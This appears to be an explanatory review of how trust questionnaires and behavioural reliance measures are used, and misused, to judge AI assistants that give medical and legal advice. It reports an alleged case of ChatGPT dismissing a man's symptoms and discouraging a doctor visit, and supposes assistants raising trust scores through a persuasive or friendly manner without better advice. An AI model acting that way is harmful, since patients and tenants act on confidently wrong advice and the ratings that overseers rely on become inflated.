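# Self-Reported Trust Scores as Deployment Metrics for AI Assistants That Give Medical and Legal Advice

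## Trust, reliance and the argument from a score to a deployment decision

A trust score is a number that summarises how far people say they trust something. Researchers who study AI assistants obtain it by asking users one or more questions, usually answered on a numbered scale, and averaging the answers for each user or across many users. Developers and health services sometimes use the score as a deployment metric, to help decide whether to release, expand or withdraw a system. This is riskiest when the assistant gives medical or legal advice, because a person who acts on a wrong answer can be seriously harmed.

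Suppose a woman who has had a tight pain in her chest since dinner describes it to a chatbot and asks whether she should go to hospital. The chatbot replies that the pain sounds muscular and can wait for her own doctor, so she decides to go to bed. Before closing the app, she answers a survey question about how much she trusts the assistant, choosing 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Her rating of 4 records how she felt at that moment about the assistant, or perhaps about that one answer, since the question did not specify. She reads the same words and feels the same pain whether she has pulled a muscle or is having a heart attack, so she gives the same 4, even though the advice saves her a night in a waiting room in the first case and may kill her in the second. The rating also does not show what she would have done without the chatbot. She may have already decided to stay at home, or she may have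 doubted the answer and gone to bed because she was afraid of the hospital bill.

A pastor in Florida has sued OpenAI over a case with some of these features. According to Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, he alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly described his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while the people around him urged him to go to hospital. He entered intensive care on 13 July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. These are one plaintiff's allegations, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

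The woman's question is an ordinary one to ask a chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 US adults in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Health use is more common among younger people, at 44% of adults under 30 compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Overall chatbot use has grown quickly. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites another Pew finding that 49% of US adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. The growth in health use is harder to measure. PBS reported an October 2025 Pew figure of about two in ten adults who get health information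 from chatbots at least sometimes, but the question was different from the one in the June 2026 survey, so the difference between that figure and the 34% is not a clean measure of growth.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of these health users call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. These ratings have the same weakness as the woman's score of 4, because people can find an answer helpful without knowing whether it is correct.

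### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) supplied the definition of trust that much of the later research starts from. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Trust in this sense requires having something at stake. A user who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol out of curiosity is not vulnerable to the answer, so if she rates her trust at 5, it is unclear what the rating measures.

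Mayer and colleagues had workplaces in mind, and they limited their definition to trust in parties who seem to the person trusting them to act by choice. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. It is debatable whether a chatbot meets this condition. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, avoid the question by defining trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and by allowing the agent to be a machine. The definitions differ slightly, since a willingness is closer to action than an attitude is, but both treat trust as a state of mind that precedes the act. Combined, they define trust as a user's attitude towards an assistant or its advice, specifically a willingness to depend on it when something is at stake.

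An assistant's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust, regardless of how users feel about it. For medical or legal advice, it depends heavily on how often the advice is correct and how bad the errors are. Users' beliefs about trustworthiness can be mistaken. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that most existing questionnaires confuse these beliefs with trust by measuring what people think of a system's properties and labelling the result trust.

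Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's advice. Mayer and colleagues point out that being willing to take a risk is not itself risky. In their model, people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. The woman might therefore follow the chatbot's advice about a sore knee and ignore its advice about her heart, even though she trusts it equally both times. They also insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "to do what?", because someone who is good at one task may not be good at another. A chatbot that explains laboratory results well may be poor at deciding who needs an ambulance.

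Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A man may trust a chatbot that tells him to go to hospital but stay home because he has two small children asleep and nobody to leave them with. Lee and See describe a similar case in industry, where operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it.

Reliance without trust tends to appear where people lack alternatives. HealthDay reported that among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to. The figures do not show how much those people trusted the chatbot, but a patient might think little of it and still follow its recommendations because they cannot afford anything better. A count of users who follow the advice would not distinguish that patient from a satisfied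 one.

People can also trust a system that does not deserve it. A tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to respond to an eviction notice. It tells her clearly and confidently that she has thirty days, but the law where she lives gives her ten. She trusts the answer completely and misses the deadline.

Users should rely on advice appropriately, which means following it when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Lee and See give examples of each that predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

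Appropriate reliance requires more than good average results. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well but is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. That person will also accept the system's advice when it is wrong.

### Trust that matches the system

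If trust can be too high as well as too low, a higher score is not automatically better. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities calibration. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. We can't tell whether the woman's 4 is well calibrated without knowing how good the chatbot is at assessing chest pain, which her rating doesn't measure.

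They add a second idea, resolution, which bears even more closely on trust scores. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large changes in what the system can do produce only small changes in trust. A mean score can conceal poor resolution entirely. Take 100 users, of whom 80 receive correct advice and 20 receive wrong advice, and consider some invented ratings:

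| Mean rating after correct advice | Mean rating after wrong advice | Overall trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3.75 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Users in the top row can tell good advice from bad, users in the middle row cannot, and users in the bottom row take good advice for bad and bad advice for good. A developer who sees only the overall score would treat all three groups alike.

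### Validity belongs to the inference

A questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure trust, because trust is an attitude. Mayer and colleagues recommend a survey or similar instrument for measuring a person's willingness to be vulnerable. The problem is what people infer from the answers.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argues that validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test's scores and the actions people take based on it, rather than a property of the test itself. He applies this to questionnaires as much as to examinations. For example, a doctor who clears a patient for surgery on weight alone has made a bad inference, even if the scale is accurate.

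The same trust questionnaire can support one conclusion but not another. If a team wants to know which of two welcome messages leaves patients more willing to depend on an assistant, it needs little more than a sound measure of that willingness. Whether the assistant should advise people with chest pain is a much larger question, and the team would need much more evidence linking the scores to the answer.

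Two older terms help locate a weak step in the argument from a trust score to a deployment decision. Construct validity, in the narrow sense, is the degree to which a questionnaire measures what it is named after. Criterion validity is the degree to which its scores predict an outcome that matters, such as following advice. Messick includes criterion validity in a broader concept of construct validity, and he warns that a simple correlation between a score and an outcome is not enough for validation. He adds that a questionnaire can be too narrow and miss part of what it is meant to measure, or it can measure something extraneous, as a history test does when it penalises slow readers. A trust questionnaire would have the second fault if users gave an assistant higher marks for its pleasant manner.

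### The argument in five premises

Google Research used trust scores as part of a case for deploying AMIE, a conversational medical AI system. It reports that in a clinical study, patients' trust in AI increased after they used the system, human supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety, and diagnostic accuracy was comparable to that of primary care doctors. Google Research concludes from these results that supervised deployment is feasible, conversationally safe and well received. The accuracy and safety results provide evidence that a trust questionnaire could not. Google Research presents the increase in trust as good news, but whether it is depends on how much the patients trusted AI beforehand and how much trust the system deserves.

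An argument that ran from the trust score alone would need all the missing steps. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The score measures trust.
2. Trust, measured in this way, predicts reliance.
3. Higher scores go with better advice and with more appropriate reliance.
4. Differences in score do not come from features unrelated to the quality of the advice.
5. What holds between users also holds between systems, and it continues to hold when developers optimise for the score.

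Therefore, a system with a high enough trust score is fit to deploy.

The argument first assumes that the score measures trust, a claim about construct validity that is less certain than it seems. Kopka and colleagues observe that applied studies often measure trust as a secondary outcome, with a single question that the researchers wrote themselves. An answer to such a question might reflect trust, relief or general satisfaction.

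Whether trust scores predict reliance is a question of criterion validity, and testing it requires a record of what users did. Asking users whether they would follow the advice only measures a second attitude. Mayer and colleagues argued in 1995 that researchers must measure risk-taking as actual behaviour.

A strong link between trust and reliance supports deployment only if trust is also linked to the quality of the advice. Imagine an assistant that gives correct advice to 80 users in every 100 and wrong advice to the other 20, and suppose that half of each group follow it. The developer then raises trust without changing the advice, and 80% of each group follow it. The number of people acting on correct advice rises from 40 to 64, and the number acting on wrong advice rises from 10 to 16. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the six extra mistakes do. It probably is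 if the question was which cough syrup to buy, but it may be a terrible result if those six people have chest pain and stay at home. The more strongly trust drives behaviour, the more people misplaced trust will harm. Raees and Papangelis report recent evidence that trust measurements do not inform appropriate reliance, which would break the argument's link between trust and reliance.

The premise about unrelated features concerns confounds, which are factors that affect the score, the behaviour or both. They distort the apparent link between the two, or between the score and the quality of the advice. Two likely confounds are anxiety and social presence, the user's sense of dealing with another social being. A frightened patient and a calm one may rate the same answer differently, and users may rate a chatbot with a warm voice higher than a terse one that gives identical advice.

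Much research compares users of a single assistant, whereas a deployment decision usually compares assistants or versions of one, and this difference is easy to miss. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose assistant A is correct 90% of the time, and its users give it an average trust rating of 4.0 after correct advice and 3.5 after wrong advice. Assistant B is correct 70% of the time but has a friendlier manner, and its users give it 4.5 and 4.0. Within each assistant, higher ratings go with correct advice, as the argument requires. Yet A's overall score is 3.95 and B's is 4.35, so a health service that chose by trust score would pick the assistant that is wrong three times as often.

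Optimising for trust scores makes this problem worse. A developer who tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score will keep whatever raises scores, and a friendlier tone is likely to be easier to achieve than better medical advice. A correlation that researchers measured before anyone was trying to raise the score may not hold once developers start trying.

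## What trust questionnaires measure

The argument's first premise is that a trust score measures trust. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they write statements, called items, that a trusting person should agree with, and average the ratings people give them. The score depends heavily on the items, which differ greatly between questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) cites a review that found 30 separate scales for trust in technology, as well as a large number of single questions. The support these measures give the premise ranges from reasonable to almost none.

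### The Trust in Automated Systems Survey

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, also called the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) or the Trust between People and Automation scale. Users rate 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system".

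Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the scale for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped narrow a long list down to 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to one or the other, and a further group judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers then sorted the words into 12 clusters and wrote a questionnaire item from each.

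A database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University gives the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues a quality rating of 46%, because the original paper meets only 6 of 13 criteria. The paper does not define trust and reports no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues tested words, but it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements before publication.

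The item "I am familiar with the system" can raise the trust score of someone who distrusts the system. Some participants rated the word "familiarity" as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. A patient who has learned over several months that a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong is very familiar with it, and saying so raises her trust score.

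The scores may also be too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found evidence that the original questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings. The order of the items might contribute, since all five negative items come before the seven positive ones. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant on the same form can partly ignore the skew, because it should affect both. It is a bigger problem for a health service that sets a pass mark of 5 out of 7, since the form may account for part of an assistant's score.

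Despite these faults, the scores respond to obvious failures. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 US participants videos of chatbots and automated vehicles. One chatbot answered basic questions correctly and received an average trust score of 4.57. Another made mistakes such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and it scored 2.00. The experiment doesn't show that scores would also fall after errors that users usually can't recognize, such as a wrong answer to a patient about drug interactions.

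### Short forms and single questions

Twelve items are too many for users to rate after every answer, so McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). One item is "I can trust the AI assistant", and the other two cover whether the user is confident in the assistant and whether the user finds it reliable. The researchers chose items that correlated strongly with the rest of the questionnaire and with people's stated intention to follow the system's recommendations.

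The short form leaves out every negative item and every item about integrity, but its scores still fell when the researchers described an assistant that lacked integrity. They tested both versions only against people's intentions, and they acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend to.

The single questions that many researchers write themselves are quicker still, but researchers have no other answers to check the response against. If a user misreads the question or taps a number at random, the score will include that mistake. Scharowski and colleagues add that teams usually use such questions in a single study, which makes their results hard to compare with anyone else's.

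Researchers also often reword established questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, and they themselves replaced "system" with "AI". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated survey's components can easily undermine it. Changing one noun may be harmless, but evidence of validity for the old wording does not automatically apply to the new wording.

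### A scale for health advice

Kopka and colleagues built the Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice scale (TAIGHA) because they thought general trust questions were poorly suited to health advice. For example, someone who has just read three paragraphs about a rash has little basis for judging whether "the system behaves in an underhanded manner". TAIGHA respondents rate their trust in one piece of advice rather than in the assistant as a whole.

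One paper defines trust as being willing to follow an AI's health advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as avoiding the advice to protect oneself from the harm one expects it to do. Both have a cognitive part, which is what the person expects to happen, and an affective part, which is how the person feels about relying on the advice.

The researchers gave these definitions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, and had it generate 60 candidate items. Software converted each item into numbers that represent its meaning, then removed items whose wording was too similar and items that did not fall consistently into the same group, leaving 28. This selection used only the text of the items, because nobody had answered them yet.

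Ten experts, from fields including medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction, then rated the relevance of each item. Kopka and colleagues deleted 18 items that eight or fewer experts considered relevant, which left five trust items and five distrust items. Thirty lay people checked the wording, and at least 28 found each item clear.

The trust items include "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice," and the distrust items include "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." Other distrust items mention feeling tense or distressed, which an anxious patient might feel regardless of the advice.

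For the final test, the researchers recruited 385 UK adults online. Each participant read one of 27 scenarios based on real patients and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days, and looking after the problem at home. They then read advice from another OpenAI model, o3, and chose again before completing the scale. The researchers found a moderate correlation between trust scores and changes of mind.

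The participants read about strangers' symptoms and made no decisions about their own, so they could only imagine the personal stake that trust requires. Kopka and colleagues accept that the scenarios are somewhat artificial, but argue that making people with acute symptoms use an AI tool and fill in questionnaires would raise ethical concerns. That is a fair defence of the study, but it leaves open whether the items work the same way for people who are ill.

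### What internal consistency shows

Kopka and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.94 for the trust items and 0.93 for the distrust items. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to different items agree. When it is high, a person who rates one trust item highly tends to rate the others highly too.

The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. When the answers to each item are about equally spread out, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

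α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The five trust items in TAIGHA have an average correlation of 0.75, so alpha is 3.75 / 4, or 0.94. This is good evidence that a person's score does not depend much on a quirk in one item.

A very high alpha can also mean that the items are nearly the same question. The S-TIAS reaches 0.97 with only three items, which by this formula requires an average correlation between items of about 0.92. The second and third items therefore add little to the first. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in TAIGHA, whose closely correlated items suggest that it measures a narrow part of trust.

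The formula for Cronbach's alpha does not include the quality of the advice. Suppose an assistant tells 100 people with appendicitis to wait and see. If the people it convinces agree with all five trust items and the rest disagree with all five, alpha will be very high. The same answers would give the same alpha if all 100 people had indigestion and the advice were correct.

An experiment with the S-TIAS shows how a reliable questionnaire can give a misleading impression of a system. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another checked them against a few retrieved passages, and a third saw explanations from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify each fact.

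The group given explanations gave the tool an average trust score of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the group given full articles and 4.3 for the group given passages. They also accepted 86.5% of the facts, although only about 70% were correct, and they were the worst at spotting errors. The tool was equally accurate for all three groups, so its accuracy cannot explain the higher trust. Checking facts about wildlife is very different from taking medical advice, but the S-TIAS items would be much the same in either setting.

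### Are trust and distrust two things?

One way to score a questionnaire with negative items is to reverse the ratings for those items, so that a 7 for "The system is deceptive" becomes a 1, and then average all the ratings. This makes sense if distrust is simply the opposite of trust.

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. In their study, the more closely people related a word to trust, the less closely others related it to distrust, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96. But these correlations compare words, so they do not show whether one person can both trust and distrust the same system. "Hope" and "fear" might also appear to be opposites in such a study, yet a patient waiting for a biopsy result can feel both.

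Factor analysis is a more direct test. It looks for a few underlying attitudes, called factors, that could explain why answers to certain items rise and fall together. If trust and distrust are two ends of one attitude, a single factor should be enough to explain the answers to all the items.

In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, a single factor did not fit the questionnaire responses well. On an index where 0.95 or more indicates a good fit, the one-factor model scored 0.887, while a model with separate trust and distrust factors scored 0.952. On another index, where lower is better, the two-factor model scored 0.103 and missed the researchers' threshold of 0.06. The researchers still recommend reporting trust and distrust separately and advise strongly against combining them.

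McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in the same questionnaire but kept the single score. They reasoned that the questionnaire's high internal consistency (an alpha of 0.94) suggests the items measure a similar thing. This is weak evidence, because a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if it measures two things. Suppose six items measure one attitude and six measure another, with correlations of 0.7 between items in the same set and 0.4 between items in different sets. Alpha for all 12 items would be 0.93.

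The trust and distrust factors in TAIGHA have a correlation of −0.84, so people with higher trust tend to have lower distrust, and the two factors share about 70% of their variation. Kopka and colleagues described trust and distrust in a preprint as "orthogonal", meaning unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. In the journal version, they called them "related".

The two factors correlate at −0.84, which raises the question of whether they are distinct. Kopka and colleagues argue that they are, because a one-factor model fits their data significantly worse. A one-factor model is equivalent to a two-factor model with a correlation of exactly −1, so their test shows that −0.84 differs from −1 by more than chance would explain. The misfit statistic rises by 125, far more than the rise of about 4 needed for significance.

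The test shows that the trust and distrust answers are not exact opposites, but it doesn't show why. All the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, so answering habits, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, could produce the same result. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both acknowledge that wording might explain the two factors in the older questionnaire. One way to check would be to add negatively worded trust items, such as "I would hesitate to follow this advice even if I expected it to help", and see whether they group with the trust items or the distrust items.

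Scharowski and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds for separating trust from distrust. A person may justifiably trust a chatbot to write poems while distrusting its scientific references. The separation is plausible for a chatbot with many uses but less so for a single piece of advice, which is all that TAIGHA covers, and there trust and distrust are very closely related. Gefen et al. (2020) note in *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language* that survey researchers have generally had difficulty telling the two apart.

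The evidence that distrust is a separate attitude is therefore modest. Still, reporting both scores takes no extra effort, and a combined score can hide differences between users' answers. If one user answers 5 to all ten TAIGHA items and another answers 1 to all ten, both get a combined score of 3. The first may have strong mixed feelings about the advice, the second may have no feelings about it, and either may have picked the same number each time without reading the items.

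### Trust or perceived trustworthiness?

Kopka and colleagues object that most questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness instead of trust, and the wording of the older items largely supports this. "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity" are claims about the system. Two of the three S-TIAS items, "The AI assistant is reliable" and "I can trust the AI assistant", are also mainly claims about the assistant. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, likewise describes the TIAS and S-TIAS as measuring a judgement about a system's trustworthiness. The title of a newer questionnaire for language models, *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, avoids the confusion by stating what the questionnaire measures.

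Belief that an assistant is reliable and willingness to rely on it can differ. A tenant may believe that a chatbot is reliable on housing law but refuse to rely on it because she could lose her home if it is wrong. She would score high on the S-TIAS but probably lower on a TAIGHA item about feeling comfortable following the advice, if someone adapted that item to law.

The objection has limits, though. Mayer and colleagues treated beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity as the grounds for trust, so these beliefs will often rise and fall with trust. TAIGHA's trust score overlaps considerably with the older survey, with a correlation of 0.67. TAIGHA also includes items about beliefs, such as "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health."

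The first premise is therefore roughly right for TAIGHA, at least for people judging imagined symptoms. It is weaker for the older survey and the S-TIAS, which mostly measure a belief that usually accompanies trust, and weakest for a single untested question.

### Relational scales for generative AI

Some researchers think questionnaires about reliability and competence miss part of how people trust a chatbot. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the 22-item Human-AI Trust Scale from existing questionnaires, interviews and two rounds of surveys in China and the United States. They found four factors, which they call affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

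The affective items go well beyond feeling comfortable with a piece of advice. They include "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me". These items may well reflect how people relate to chatbots. Overall scores on the scale were higher among people who used generative AI more often, but also among people who reported feeling more addicted to it, so a high score is not always desirable.

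The overall score would combine friendship with competence, which is a problem for a medical or legal assistant. Six of the 22 items measure affective trust. If a developer made an assistant more companionable and users rated it two points higher on each of those items, the overall average would rise by more than half a point, even if ratings of competence stayed the same. A health service using the scale would need to look at the four scores separately.

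### Comparing groups and languages

A score may also mean different things for different people. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of trust tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually model the answer to an item like this:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to trust, and the intercept is the answer to expect at a fixed baseline level of trust. Suppose older patients trust an assistant as much as younger ones but dislike calling themselves "comfortable" with anything medical, which lowers their intercept by half a point. Their average answer will also be half a point lower. A hospital would wrongly conclude that they trust the assistant less, and might spend money reassuring them.

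Researchers test for this in stages. They check whether the groups have the same factors, then the same loadings, and then the same intercepts. They can compare the groups' average scores only if the intercepts match. If only the factors and loadings match, they can still compare how trust relates within each group to other things, such as how often people use the assistant.

Kopka and colleagues have not yet run these tests on TAIGHA. They validated it only in English, with UK participants whose average age was 30. About 60% of the participants had a university degree. They warn that it needs further testing across ages, genders, education levels and languages. Until then, a lower TAIGHA score among older patients, or patients who complete a translated version, could be due to the questionnaire as much as to lower trust.

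Sun and colleagues tested their scale across genders and countries. It held up well between men and women. Between China and the United States, the factors and loadings matched, but the researchers had to let the intercepts of some items differ. This means Chinese and American users with the same level of trust answered those items differently, so simply comparing the two countries' average scores could be misleading.

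## How reliance is measured from behaviour

To test whether trust scores predict reliance, researchers need a record of what people do with advice, which is hard to get. A log of what the woman with chest pain did that evening would show that she went to bed, as the chatbot suggested, but not whether she would have done so anyway.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments deal with this problem by having participants answer each case twice, once before and once after they see the assistant's advice. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design, with the participant as the judge and the assistant as the advisor. Kopka and colleagues used this design when they tested TAIGHA.

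*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains why researchers need to record a person's answer before showing them the advice. Without that first answer, researchers cannot distinguish a person whom the advice misled from one who would have been wrong anyway. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two men with numb arms that they each have a trapped nerve, and both stay at home. If one had been about to call an ambulance and the other had already planned to stay at home, the advice changed only the first man's decision.

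The simplest measure of reliance, the agreement rate, ignores the first answer:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

The switch rate uses it, and counts only cases where the user and the assistant disagreed at first:

switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / cases of initial disagreement

Agreement rate and switch rate can give very different impressions of reliance. Suppose a nurse already agrees with an assistant on 70 of 100 cases and ignores its advice on the other 30. A second nurse initially agrees with it on 40 cases and switches to its answer on 30 of the remaining 60. Both have an agreement rate of 70%, but the first nurse's switch rate is 0% and the second's is 50%.

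If the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A tenant thinks her landlord owes her £1,000, a chatbot says £2,000, and she decides to claim £1,500. Her weight of advice is the £500 change in her answer divided by the £1,000 gap between her first answer and the chatbot's, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had claimed the full £2,000. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first answer. It also depends only on the size of the change, so the tenant would still score 0.5 if she lowered her claim to £500.

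None of these measures accounts for whether the advice is correct. If the landlord really owes £1,000, the tenant would have done better to ignore the chatbot.

### Good switches and bad switches

Schemmer and colleagues therefore split reliance into two parts. On a question with two possible answers, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The researchers set aside the four in which the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell whether those users relied on the assistant or on themselves. From the other four they calculate two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

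RAIR = wrong first answers that the user corrects after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

RSR = right first answers that the user keeps after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the user's wrong initial answers that the user corrects after getting right advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the user's right initial answers that the user keeps after getting wrong advice. A perfect user would score 1 on both.

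In a hypothetical example, two groups decide whether patients in written cases need emergency care. Each group first disagrees with the assistant in 60 cases. The assistant is right in 40 of them and the group is right in the other 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the assistant is right (of 40) | 30 | 38 |
| Switches when the assistant is wrong (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Switch rate | 42/60 = 70% | 42/60 = 70% |
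| RAIR | 30/40 = 0.75 | 38/40 = 0.95 |
| RSR | 8/20 = 0.40 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Correct final answers (of 60) | 38 | 54 |

Wrong advice misleads group A three times as often as the other group, and group A ends up with 16 fewer correct answers. A developer who tracked only the switch rate would miss both differences.

Even RAIR and RSR count every mistake equally. If group B's four bad switches involve heart attacks and group A's twelve involve sprained ankles, group B's switches do more harm. A health service would need to look at the cases behind the ratios, or calculate the ratios separately for emergencies.

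Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on a much less serious task. They asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that influenced it highlighted. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. RSR was similar in both groups, at 71.9% and 69.5%.

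The average trust scores were almost identical, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. Participants with higher trust tended to accept more advice, both right and wrong, which gave them a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. Both effects were small.

An assistant's design can have the same double effect. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people shown explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people shown no explanation. A team that measured only how often the AI corrected users' mistakes would have counted the examples as an improvement.

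### Telling good advice from bad

A person might follow wrong advice because they cannot tell that it is wrong, or because they accept nearly everything. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate these explanations using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. It starts with two proportions, both taken from cases of initial disagreement. H is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. For questions with two possible answers, H is the same as RAIR, and F is 1 − RSR. From these come two new numbers:

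d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The number d′ measures how well the user tells good advice from bad, and is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The number c measures the user's general tendency to accept or reject advice, with negative values for a tendency to accept and positive values for a tendency to reject.

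For group A, d′ is 0.42 and c is −0.46. For group B, d′ is 2.49 and c is −0.40. The two groups are almost equally ready to accept advice, but group B is far better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Suppose the developer gives the assistant a more persuasive tone, which makes group A readier to accept advice but no better at judging it. If the group now accepts 90% of the right advice, then at the same d′ it will accept about 80% of the wrong advice. It gains only two correct answers, going from 38 to 40, and follows 16 pieces of wrong advice instead of 12. Yet its switch rate rises from 70% to 87%, which looks like a large improvement.

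*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar pattern. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

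Berger and colleagues applied the theory to ten existing datasets, containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. These people were roughly as poor as group A at telling good advice from bad, but they tended to reject advice, whereas group A tended to accept it. The AI was right more often than they were when the two disagreed, so they would have got more answers right by always accepting its advice.

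A count of right answers doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, so it can't show by itself that patients should always accept advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". Suppose that wrongly staying at home with chest pain is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary trip to hospital. A patient should then follow advice to stay at home only if the probability that it is right is above about 95% (odds of 20 to 1).

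The method also needs a reasonable number of cases. If a user accepts all four pieces of correct advice in a short test, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which makes H 4.5/5, or 0.9. This makes z(H) finite, but four cases still give only a rough estimate of one person's judgement.

### Disagreement about what to count

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental studies and identified three views of appropriate reliance, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. Ten studies take the traditional view, ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two take the dominance view, which focuses on whether the technology's influence helps or harms the user's decisions.

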